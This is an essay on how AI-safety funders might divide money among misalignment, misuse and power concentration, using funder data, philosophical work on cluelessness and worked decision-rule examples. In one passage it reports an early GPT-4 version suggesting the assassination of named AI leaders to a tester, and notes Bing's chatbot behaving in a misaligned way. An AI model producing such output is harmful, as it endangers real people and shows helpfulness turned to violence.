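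Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the panels together, about 3 per cent of the round, although the freedom panel appeared to do very well. That panel's largest listed recommendation, almost $1.6 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, best known for its warnings about misaligned superintelligence. The next largest, about $1 million, was for Principles of Intelligence, which supports alignment research. The fund notes that reviewers crossed the boundaries between panels so much that the divisions mean less than they would otherwise.

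There may be good reasons for these choices. Someone who cares about freedom might support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because preventing superintelligence from being built would also prevent anyone from using it to rule the world. Another $10.71 million went to applications aimed at both freedom and fairness, and some of these may deal with power concentration. Tallinn's own preferences also affected the totals. Still, a donor who expected the freedom panel to spend mainly on power concentration would have been surprised.

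It seems an earmark has to restrict which grants can be made, as well as who judges them. For instance, a shared fund could reserve a fifth of its money for projects whose main benefit, in an outside reviewer's opinion, is to reduce power concentration, and carry over any of that money it doesn't spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something stricter in other fields. Its 2026 rounds for climate change and animal welfare each have an estimated $2 million to $4 million, and its reviewers in these rounds see only applications on their own theme.

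An earmark that strict would probably prevent capture, but it would also turn a fifth of the shared fund into a separate budget for one risk. A defender of shared funds can still say that the other four fifths remain free for whatever looks best. This may be better than dividing the whole fund into three, particularly for a funder who thinks one risk is neglected and has no strong opinion about the other two.

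### What worldview diversification implies

People who want separate budgets sometimes appeal to Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which explains why his organisation supported several causes at once. He argued that a large funder should put significant money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible if it is very unsure which is right and extra money for any one of them soon achieves much less. He guessed that in causes like AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much good.

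Suppose a funder can choose among ten causes, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose also that spending the whole budget on any one cause does only twice as much good as spending a tenth of it there. If a tenth of the budget produces 1 unit of good in an ordinary cause, it produces 5 in the best one. The whole budget would then produce 10 units in the best cause, but 14 if split equally among all ten. So it can make sense to spread the money even if the funder knows which cause is best.

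Karnofsky says that diversification does not mean dividing resources evenly. He thinks diversifying makes no sense for someone who gives $100,000 a year, or when one cause is better by orders of magnitude. His examples are choices such as helping people or helping chickens, and he counts "potential risks from advanced AI" as a single cause. So the essay does not argue for dividing money within AI risk, although its two conditions for diversifying might hold there too.

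One of his other arguments applies less well to AI. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich, and he thinks they would commit the rich one to spending something on what each of the others cares about. That works for people who disagree about whether chickens matter. But someone who fears misalignment and someone who fears bioterrorism mostly both want to avoid a catastrophe, and they disagree about the facts. In their case, the argument for separate budgets has to rest mainly on diminishing returns.

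### How the large funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, divides its AI money mainly by method. It has separate teams for technical research, policy and field-building, and another that plans in case AI transforms the world within a few years. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It is unclear whether these sums include its policy grants. The technical team alone granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of a training placement with that team. In 2026 the organisation made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

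Biosecurity is the exception, with its own team and its own total, which grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals on engineered biological threats, citing as one reason that AI could make it easier for people to develop new biological weapons. The biosecurity total is close to a category budget for misuse, but it doesn't cover cyberattacks.

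The OpenAI Foundation uses several principles to divide its work on AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme, for which the foundation initially named three areas: the effects of AI on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. The first is defined by who might suffer, the second by a danger, and the third mostly by a method, since it includes independent tests, industry standards and basic research. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports on the foundation's plans for 2026, but that sum also covers medicine, jobs and support for communities. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, for example, mentions a first $100 million for life sciences and curing diseases.

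None of the three is power concentration. A foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI company may not be the best sponsor for work on that risk anyway, since the company would hold some of the power in question.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money by grantmaker and expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, moved roughly $60 million into AI safety in 2025. Its call for work on power concentration is organised by danger. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, began a $10 million programme in 2025 that is defined by method, funding basic research on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also studies misuse, but the fund it launched that year covers a single danger. It provides more than £15 million for research on alignment and on controlling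 AI systems that may be misaligned.

No large funder seems to run pure category budgets for misalignment, misuse and power concentration. The closest examples are budgets for single risks at different institutions, such as biosecurity at Coefficient Giving and power concentration at Longview. Together they somewhat resemble the equal split, with different organisations covering different risks, but the amounts are far from equal and nobody chose the proportions. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation select many of the same areas. If the two largest funders favour the same areas, they could easily leave the same gaps.

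A smaller funder should therefore look at the whole field before dividing its own money. The foundation with $30 million could put $10 million into alignment research, where Coefficient Giving alone spends many times that. It could instead put the $10 million into work on power concentration, where it would be two and a half times the only public grant round Hadshar knew of in 2025. If Karnofsky is roughly right about diminishing returns, the money would probably accomplish more there, provided there are people who can use it.

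### Too few grantmakers

Most of these organisations have too few people to spend their money well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. It is hiring, and it is training junior grantmakers through MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety. These trainees help to investigate grants and plan new projects.

Separate budgets are harder to run because they require more specialists. By Karnofsky's rule of thumb, a foundation with one budget for each danger needs three full-time specialists and several informed colleagues. Their salaries would be a small part of $30 million, but very few people may understand power concentration well enough to do the job. A foundation with only one good generalist might do better to run a single fund and ask outside experts for advice.

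A single fund may not save work, though. Judging a cross-cutting project properly means estimating its effect on three dangers, including any harm it might do, while a biosecurity officer can concentrate on one. A generalist who is short of time will probably judge the danger she knows best and rely on the applicant's claims about the others, which is how a shared fund drifts towards one view.

The shortage also favours organisations that grantmakers already know, because renewing a large grant takes much less time than finding someone to start a new organisation. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both may deserve the money, but a risk with a few dozen specialists has few organisations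 that could take a grant of that size, so it will tend to lose out when grantmakers are in a hurry. EA Funds thinks that the whole field has too few organisations to absorb the incoming money, and power concentration must be among the worst cases.

If the foundation reserves $10 million for power concentration, much of the money might go unspent for a year or two. Coefficient Giving argues against this kind of delay because organisations need time to hire and make plans, and money they receive now is worth more to them than money in two years. The foundation could instead start by hiring someone to work only on power concentration, or by letting a specialist such as Longview spend part of the money. It could then set the size of the budget once they have found out how much the field can use.

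## The case against trusting claims of robustness

Supporters of separate budgets can accept that cross-cutting work does a little good against every risk but object that it does too little. Sceptics may also doubt that it does any good against some risks. A project may look helpful under every view because its supporters described it vaguely, left out a view under which it doesn't help, or stopped looking once they had found the benefits.

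### One name for different projects

Suppose a foundation puts $10 million into "evaluation" after three advisers with different views all endorsed it. The adviser who fears misalignment has in mind tests for hidden aims. The one who fears misuse wants to know whether a model can guide a beginner through growing a virus. The one who fears a coup wants to test whether a model would help its own company's executives break the law. These tests need different experts, and the last may need permission from the executives it could expose. If the foundation hires a team of virologists, it will have funded only the misuse tests, and the tests the other two advisers had in mind will not be done.

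"Security" can mislead in the same way, since protection against foreign hackers does little to prevent misuse by a chief executive. Even "alignment" covers work with opposite effects. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages, first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. Between the stages, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. In one sense the first stage had aligned the model, because it did what its user wanted, but it had also made misuse easier. OpenAI apparently never planned to release that version, but a grant for "alignment" could pay for either kind of training. Guest and colleagues therefore want funders to ask researchers which hazards their work addresses and whether it will still help with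 more capable systems.

An advocate of cross-cutting work can reply that only the label is vague. Some projects are the same under several views of the risk. For example, the same alignment audit can address both misalignment and power concentration. Other projects differ but share expensive parts. A secure facility where outsiders can examine unreleased models would be useful for all three advisers' tests.

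This seems right, and it means that a funder should judge the facility or audit itself, not its label. But if her $10 million has to pay for three separate teams, each with its own test, she has made an equal split, even if she calls it "evaluation". She may have good reasons to do that, but she can't claim that funding evaluation is better than an equal split because it is broader.

### A view left off the list

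A project is robust only to the views someone has checked it against. Suppose the funder adds a fourth view, that open competition is the main safeguard. On this view, AI will stay reasonably safe and accountable as long as many developers can challenge the leaders, including small companies and people who publish their models for anyone to use.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) stops short of this view but contains some of the best arguments for it. Rival developers have the expertise to notice malpractice at another company and a motive to expose it. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. Competition also gives companies a strong reason to sell their best systems early, widely and cheaply, so no single company keeps the most powerful AI to itself. A government could order a monopoly to share its technology and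 later withdraw the order, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive.

Some popular proposals look robust only if a funder leaves out certain views of the risk. Guest and colleagues suggest licences for risky AI systems, limits on access to very large clusters of chips, and limits on open releases of the most powerful models. A funder who considered only misalignment and misuse might call all three robust, but someone who relies on open competition would probably reject them because each makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. Guest and colleagues themselves note that restricting access to chips might concentrate power.

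The four candidates for cross-cutting work would probably stay on the list, but only in certain versions. A security standard that a rich company can easily afford might ruin a small one, and a standard that forbids anyone to publish model weights would end open models. Transparency requirements look better, especially if small developers are exempt, because disclosures give rivals something to criticise. Evaluations are welcome as a source of information, but less so if a company must wait for one of a few approved testers before it can release a model. Tools for better collective judgement would be fine if there were many suppliers, but worrying if everyone relied on the same one.

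The obvious reply is that every project looks bad under some view of the risk. Support for open models, for example, looks bad if only a few closely guarded projects can keep AI-designed weapons out of circulation. A funder who requires a project to look good under every view anyone has thought of will fund nothing. She only has to include views she finds plausible, and she can accept a slight harm under an unlikely one. She can also often change the project. A security grant could pay for free tools that small developers can use, for instance, which would answer much of the objection about cost. But if she calls a project robust, she has to say which views she considered.

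### One change with opposite effects

Forethought's paper, which it describes as a rough research note, is the most careful attempt to assess how one proposal would affect several dangers. The proposal is for the United States and its allies to merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. Forethought finds it fairly clear that this would put a lot of power in one place. It finds the benefits one might expect, stopping a dangerous race and making AI models easier to guard, less clear.

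Merging Western AI companies into one project would make them race less. But teams within the project might still compete, and regulation might have slowed the companies down without a merger. The merger would also end any competition to be the safest.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pools its computing power, it might pull far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead at the most dangerous stage, when AI is about to surpass people. So speeding up now could mean less racing later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or it might try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when a pause was needed.

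A merger's effect on theft is just as complicated. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them, and probably help from the government's best security experts. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might strike earlier and harder. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have, thieves would also have more ways in. Forethought concludes that a merger would be more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive.

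A single western AI project would concentrate power, though it is unclear by how much. No western rival would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, so it would be easier to build a secret loyalty into the AI. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can give one project far more attention than five. Rules could limit some of this, but Forethought asks what would make the project follow them once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

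The same merger might therefore raise or lower the risk of misalignment, would probably make misuse by weaker groups somewhat less likely, and would make power concentration worse. Forethought's best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because of power concentration. That guess depends partly on how large the dangers are. In its note, Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who put it at 50 per cent could accept all the reasoning about racing and theft and still want the merger, if she thought it would give the West time to slow down.

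Forethought recommends trying to get a good version of whichever arrangement comes about, instead of campaigning for or against a merger. It thinks how well a project is run matters much more than how many projects there are. Its examples of work that would help either way are developing reliable methods to prevent secret loyalties and researching better information security. It also suggests designs that would avoid the worst of each arrangement. For example, a single project could be limited to safety tests and the first stage of training. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

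This is a sensible way for a funder to deal with a possible sign reversal, and it could be used for other policies too. But "good either way" here means good whether there is one project or several, not necessarily good against misalignment, misuse and power concentration.

Defenders of cross-cutting work have two good replies. Merging a country's leading AI companies would change almost everything at once, while most grants are small enough for someone to trace their main side effects. And specialised work can also do harm. Guest and colleagues list several ways in which alignment work might backfire, besides speeding up AI progress in general:

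- A developer may keep a very unreliable system in the laboratory because a disaster would hurt the company too. If alignment research makes the system somewhat safer, the developer may release it, since the company gets the profits and most of the remaining risk falls on other people. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley".
- If a totalitarian government controls an AI system, better alignment may only make the system more obedient, for instance when the government uses it for mass surveillance.
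- Partial success can make people complacent. When Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that was blatantly misaligned, it could apparently have used existing methods to make it behave better. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because people learned about the problem without much harm, and the same methods might not have worked on more capable systems.

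They are still confident that alignment work can be very beneficial if funders take precautions. But an officer who is responsible only for misalignment has little reason to ask what an obedient AI would do for a dictator. Sign reversal is therefore a reason to check how every grant affects the other risks, whichever budget pays for it.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

The sceptic's objections so far concern side effects that a careful funder could find. Philosophers have raised a more general worry, that an action's effects continue for as long as the world does, and the distant ones may matter far more than any we can predict.

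Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with someone helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay almost certainly means a different child, who goes on to do different things and have different descendants. These effects will not neatly cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will typically be around 80 units above or below zero, and this gap grows with the number of effects. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady made the world better.

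Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. We should give both the same probability, so the unknown effects add nothing to the expected value of either choice. We can then decide based on the foreseeable benefit to her.

Greaves is more troubled by cases where we have reasons to expect better long-run effects from each choice and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, though parents may also have fewer children when more of them survive. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments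 to provide it themselves. These arguments are too different to match up in pairs like the stories about the dictator, so we can't assume that they cancel. Another discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that this distinction between harmless and troubling cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019; journal version 2021) considers what might follow for donors by comparing a charity that distributes antimalarial bednets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The nets look better on these figures alone. But if they changed the chance of human extinction by even a minute amount, that effect could outweigh the lives saved, because so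 many people might live in the future. We don't know whether the nets would raise or lower that chance.

Mogensen thinks that someone this ignorant may not be able to give each outcome a single probability. A reasonable person might instead consider a set of probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence. Under the "maximality rule", she prefers one option to another only if every assignment in the set gives it a higher expected value. If the assignments disagree, she may choose either.

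*A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, a 2026 essay, gives an example from AI policy. Suppose someone thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe is anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent. Suppose also that if the pause didn't reduce the risk, it would raise it by the same amount. The pause is a good idea at 65 per cent and a bad one at 45 per cent, so the rule permits them to support it or not.

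Oddly, the maximality rule can allow someone to pass up a sure gain. Mogensen discusses a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if a statement is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, but someone who is sufficiently unsure about the statement may turn down each bet in turn without breaking the rule. A foundation could make a similar mistake if it required every grant to be robust on its own. A grant for stricter government oversight of AI companies might restrain executives but strengthen officials, while a grant to help courts and journalists investigate the government might restrain officials but do nothing about executives. Together, the two grants could help whether the threat turns out to come from executives or officials.

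Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled out the maximality rule, not that it is correct, and he is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual priorities are right. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is more radical. He points out that we can't imagine many of the futures that matter, and argues that our intuitions about which strategy is best can't account for them precisely enough. In August 2026 an online forum received 76 essays in reply, according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*. One of the prize-winners, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, explores whether one choice can be better justified than another even when the probability assignments don't all agree. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, gave out several prizes but withheld a special one worth up to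 $50,000, and the dispute remains far from settled.

Whoever is right, cluelessness gives a funder no reason to prefer category budgets. Mogensen has the same doubts about efforts to reduce the risks from AI and synthetic biology, since nobody can observe whether they improve the distant future. If we can't tell whether a transparency law makes the next thousand years better, we can't tell whether DNA screening does either. Preventing an epidemic saves lives, which has the uncertain effects on population that Greaves describes. Both the equal split and leaving the money unspent would be as hard to defend as cross-cutting work.

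The sceptic might answer that specialised work has simpler effects, which is a fair reason to be more confident about what it will do over the next few years. An air filter removes germs from a room, whereas a transparency law has to change what the public knows, then what it demands, and then what companies do. A funder can learn more about these near-term effects from trials and past laws, but the filter's simplicity is no evidence about effects in the distant future.

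Greaves also points out that governments face the same problem when they go to war or raise taxes, and individuals face it when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children. Most people still manage to decide. She doesn't think this settles the matter, but it suggests that a foundation may act on the effects it can foresee. It should then use "robust" only for those effects, because nobody has shown that any grant helps under every view when all its consequences are included.

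### Harm that nobody has looked for

A project may also look harmless because nobody has searched for the harm. In a 2026 question-and-answer session, *AMA*, DiGiovanni gave the example of campaigns to get people to eat less beef. He guessed that many people who care about animals thought these campaigns were clearly good until they noticed that people might eat smaller animals instead. More animals could then suffer, because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow. He admitted that such reversals are harder to find in work on the long-term future, partly because people in that field are already very unsure. Ben West, another participant, said that such examples didn't make him more worried.

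The example doesn't show how often AI safety projects have hidden harms, but a funder can see why the quality of the search matters. Suppose half of all proposals would do serious harm under some view of the risk. A quick check catches such a harm one time in ten, a thorough check catches it eight times in ten, and neither raises false alarms. A proposal that passes the quick check still has about a 47 per cent chance of being harmful, down from 50. One that passes the thorough check has about a 17 per cent chance. A foundation that described both proposals as having "no known downsides" would be hiding this difference in risk.

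Forethought's note is a mild example of this. It traces a long series of possible effects, good and bad, of merging AI projects. It then recommends research into information security as good either way, without examining that recommendation in the same way. The recommendation may well be correct, but a reader can't conclude that security work has fewer bad effects just because the note mentions fewer.

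The problem affects specialised work as well, though probably less. A project that claims to help with three dangers has to pass three checks, and the applicant has a reason to describe only its benefits under each view. Guest and colleagues suggest that applicants for alignment money should explain in detail how their project reduces risk, and that outsiders should then look for flaws in the explanation. A foundation could pay for the same scrutiny of anything an applicant calls robust.

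The foundation could also be too wary, since a clever critic can invent a harmful effect for any project. It should ask critics how likely and how large the harm would be, and not drop a grant merely because someone has thought of a bad outcome.

### Five questions for any claim of robustness

A funder can turn these doubts into questions to ask before making a grant. The imaginary system for monitoring AI companies' staff, which seemed to help equally against all three dangers, is a good test case for those questions.

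1. *What exactly is the money for?* "Monitoring" could mean software that reports to the chief executive or software that also reports to an independent board. The second might catch a chief executive who plans a coup. The first would leave it to him to decide whether to act on the warning. It also matters whether the system records what AI models do on their own or only what employees ask them to do.

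2. *What would people who hold each view say it does?* The funder should ask them about this system, not about monitoring in general. Someone who fears misalignment may want it to watch the models more closely than the staff. Someone who fears bioterrorism may point out that the four people in the rented laboratory are customers, whom the system never sees. And someone who relies on open competition would ask what it costs a small company.

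3. *By what route could it do harm?* An executive could use the records to find out which employees are collecting evidence against him. The monitoring system might then discourage whistleblowers.

4. *Does it beat the equal split?* If the companies can use only $3 million for the system, the right comparison is with $1 million for the best specialised project against each danger. The funder needs estimates for those projects too, and they should come from people who would be happy to see the specialised projects win.

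5. *What finding would change the verdict?* Before a full grant, the foundation could pay for a trial in which testers stage 50 suspicious acts inside a company, some of them with a senior executive's account. It should write down beforehand how many the system has to catch. If the system catches most of the junior employees and none of the executives, it might still be worth buying as protection against thieves on the staff, but the funder should stop counting it as work against power concentration.

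## What different decision rules recommend

Once a proposal has passed those five questions, a funder may have estimates she more or less believes for it and for its specialised rivals. Another funder with the same estimates might still choose differently, because people disagree about how far to rely on probabilities when the evidence for them is thin.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a foundation has $30 million to spend on reducing the dangers of misalignment, misuse and power concentration. It scores each project by the good it would do against each danger if it received all the money. Alignment research scores 10 against misalignment, DNA screening scores 10 against misuse, and legal work on contracts between AI companies and governments scores 10 against power concentration. Each project scores zero against the other two dangers. A point represents the same amount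 of good against any danger, provided that danger turns out to be the serious one. The good a project does is proportional to its funding, so splitting the money equally among the three projects scores 3.33 against each danger.

A cross-cutting project that scores 4 against every danger does more good than splitting the money, whichever danger is serious. A project that scores 3 against every danger is still robust, but a foundation that chose it for its breadth would do a tenth less good than if it had split the money, again whichever danger is serious.

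If funders split their money equally among specialists in *n* dangers, each specialist gets 1/*n* of it. To do better than the split against every danger, a cross-cutting project has to be more than 1/*n* as effective as the specialist in each one. That means more than half as effective with two dangers, and more than a fifth with five. A longer list lowers the threshold, but the project has to exceed it against more dangers. If it does nothing against the fifth danger, the split does better there, however well the project does against the others.

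The score a cross-cutting project needs also depends on how effective each specialist project is. If masks and air filters scored 20 against misuse, a cross-cutting project would have to score above 6.67 against misuse, but still only above 3.33 against each of the other two dangers.

### Three ways to choose

A funder who maximises expected value weights each score by the probability of that danger and picks the option with the highest total.

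Under maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the funder picks the option whose worst score is highest. This requires no probabilities.

Minimax regret, which comes from another statistician, Leonard Savage, also uses no probabilities. The funder finds the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option where it is smallest. Regret is the gap between the score of the option she chose and the best score she could have had. If misuse proves to be the serious danger, DNA screening would have scored 10 and the cross-cutting project only 4, so a funder who chose the cross-cutting project has a regret of 6.

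| Where the $30 million goes | Expected value, equal weights | Expected value, weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 3.33 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal split | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Cross-cutting project scoring 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-cutting project scoring 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If the funder weights the dangers equally, all three rules give the same threshold. A project that scores the same against every danger beats the split if that score is above 3.33.

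Now suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that misalignment is the serious danger and a 20 per cent chance for each of the others. Alignment research then has an expected value of 6, compared with 4 for the cross-cutting project. Under the other two rules she would still choose the cross-cutting project, even if she were 98 per cent sure about misalignment.

Karnofsky defends the gamble by arguing that investors diversify partly because they might go bankrupt, but nothing comparable happens to a foundation whose grants do no good, so it can accept that risk for a large enough expected benefit. This seems right if the probabilities are well founded. A funder who guessed the 60 per cent has less reason to act on it. But she may not need an exact figure, because alignment research has the higher expected value only if the probability of misalignment is above 40 per cent. If she puts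 it between 25 and 35 per cent, expected value also favours the cross-cutting project. If her range is 30 to 60 per cent, she has to refine her estimate or use another rule.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy, note that Savage offered minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities but certain that some option keeps the largest loss acceptably small. In the invented example, even the best option under this rule has a maximum regret of 6 out of a possible 10, so it is doubtful that his condition holds. Savage also saw that the rule can be undemocratic, because it gives a view the same weight whether it has one supporter or a hundred.

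A single adviser could exploit this by adding a fourth danger, against which a new specialist scores 10 and the cross-cutting project scores nothing. A four-way split scores 2.5 against every danger, so it now wins under both maximin and minimax regret. It wins even if everyone else thinks the fourth danger has a 1 per cent chance of being serious, which would give the cross-cutting project an expected score of 3.96 and the split 2.5.

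Maximin and minimax regret agree in the table only because every specialised project is equally good. If the legal work scored 4 against power concentration, and the foundation could fund only the three specialised projects, the two rules would disagree. Under maximin, the foundation would spend $16.7 million on the legal work, because the weakest project needs the most money to bring its score up to the others. Under minimax regret, it would spend nothing on the legal work, because neglecting power concentration leaves a regret of at most 4, while alignment research and DNA screening leave a regret of 5 each even if they share all the money. A funder drawn to either rule should probably try it on a case like this before adopting it.

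### Repairing a harmful project with a second grant

Suppose a grant to design limits on who can buy very large clusters of chips scores 6 against misalignment, 6 against misuse and −1 against power concentration. On its own, the grant fails any test that forbids harm. Its largest regret is 11, which is higher than the largest regret from spending the whole budget on one specialist.

A funder could instead put 10/17 of the money, about $17.6 million, into the chip limits and the other 7/17, about $12.4 million, into the legal work. The pair scores 10/17 of 6, or 3.53, against misalignment and the same against misuse. Against power concentration, the legal work adds 4.12 and the chip limits subtract 0.59, again leaving 3.53. The pair beats the equal split on every danger, although neither grant does so alone.

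A set of grants can therefore be robust as a whole. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, an essay on an online forum, makes the same argument for charitable giving in general and advises against any portfolio that another one robustly dominates. The cross-cutting project that scores 3 everywhere is dominated in this way, because the equal split is better whichever danger is serious.

In this example, the funder can check whether a repair is possible by adding up a project's three scores. Each specialist totals 10. If a project totals more than 10, some mixture of it with the specialists beats the equal split on every danger. The chip limits total 11, so such a mixture exists. If they scored −2 against power concentration, they would total 10, and the best mixture would only match the split.

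The calculation assumes that the second grant undoes the harm of the first, but it may not. If chip limits leave three companies in control of all the large clusters, better government contracts might do little to reduce that control. A grant to secure access to those clusters for universities and small developers would address the harm more directly. The foundation could also make part of the first grant depend on progress with the second, so that it doesn't pay only for the limits.

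Separate budgets make such repairs harder, because the misalignment and misuse officers each see only a score of 6, and the power concentration officer may learn of the harm too late to pair the grants.

### Searching for the ways a plan could fail

Nobody has single, agreed scores for real grants. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed Robust Decision Making for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely outcomes are or how to value them. Analysts using it start with a plan and look for plausible futures in which it fails, whereas the usual approach is to start with a forecast and look for the plan that suits it best.

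Lempert and colleagues also use "robust" more strictly than many grantmakers do. They call a plan robust only if it performs reasonably well *compared with the alternatives* across a wide range of futures, so doing a little good in all of them isn't enough.

A funder could apply the method to the cross-cutting project like this:

1. *Set out the plan, the goal and the uncertainties.* The plan is to spend all $30 million on the cross-cutting project, and the goal is to beat the equal split. The funder is unsure whether the project really scores 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the same against every danger. She is also unsure whether each specialised project scores 0, 1 or 2 against the two dangers it isn't meant for.

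2. *Work out the result in every combination.* Analysts normally use a computer model and run it hundreds or thousands of times. Here there are only 15 combinations, which the funder can work out by hand.

3. *Find what the failures have in common.* The plan wins in seven futures, loses in seven and ties in one. It always loses if the project scores 3 or less and always wins if it scores 5 or more. The specialists' side benefits matter only if it scores 4. If they have none, the project wins. If each specialist scores 1 against the other two dangers, the split also scores 4, and if each scores 2, the split wins. The funder now knows that she should spend her time on the project's own score.

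4. *Change the plan to deal with the failures.* A common way to do this is to make the plan adaptive, with a sign to watch for and a response chosen in advance. The funder could spend $6 million on the project first and have outsiders measure what it does. If it scores 4, it gets the other $24 million. If it scores only 2, that money goes to the equal split. In that case she ends up with about 3.07 against each danger, where the original plan would have left her with 2.

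5. *Ask what someone would have to believe to reject the plan.* Some doubts will remain however often she repeats the earlier steps. Suppose no trial can show whether the project scores 4 or 2, and the specialists have no side benefits. By expected value, the original plan beats the split unless she thinks the chance of the lower score is above one in three. Her advisers may find it easier to argue about that than to agree on an exact probability.

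The 2003 study applied the method to the much larger question of how to reduce pollution from economic growth in the 21st century. Plans that sped up clean technology by a fixed amount failed in some futures, and strict targets failed where they cost too much. Lempert and colleagues then tried a plan that relaxed the target whenever the cost went above 1 per cent of GDP. It did badly in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. They calculated that policymakers should keep it unless they thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of a little under a fifth.

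A water agency in southern California used the method on its own plans. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the agency's plan in 200 simulated cases and found that costs ran too high in 120. The main weakness was a combination of three conditions: at least 10 per cent less rain, less water seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Regular checks, with corrections when supply fell short, cut the number of failures to about 30, and adding extra recycling and storage cut it further to 25.

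The water agency had a model of rain, groundwater and prices, but a foundation would mostly have its staff's guesses about what a grant does. Running thousands of scenarios on those guesses doesn't make them more accurate. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends existing software for generating large numbers of scenarios, but a spreadsheet may be enough when the inputs are this rough. Lempert and colleagues think the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't varied enough, so with either tool the funder still has to worry about views she has left out.

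Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two doubts about robust satisficing, the idea behind the method, which is to choose a plan that is good enough across many futures. First, the idea may seem sensible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to the futures. For example, seven failures out of 15 sounds like nearly even odds, but only to someone who takes the 15 futures to be about equally likely. They also question whether anyone should settle for good enough. If the funder demands at least 3 points against every danger, both cross-cutting projects and the equal split pass, and she still has to pick one. She should therefore use the search to find weaknesses and improve the plan, and then choose by a rule she is willing to defend.

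The adaptive step may be the most useful part for a foundation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes something similar for AI emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in a public registry, in advance, what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. People who can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell one another how they would respond to it. A foundation's board could likewise write down, before the $6 million trial, which result would lead it to give the other $24 million to the specialists. Otherwise, staff who like the project will be tempted to call any result encouraging.

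### What the example leaves out

The example ignores diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that giving a whole cause ten times the money does twice the good. If the same held for single projects, a third of the money would do about 72 per cent of the good. The equal split would then score about 7.2 against each danger, and a cross-cutting project would have to score more than that, rather than more than 3.33, to be the better choice. At weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the split would also beat funding alignment research alone, by 7.2 to 6. These figures may exaggerate the effect, since the guess was about whole causes, but diminishing returns still favour spreading the money over several projects.

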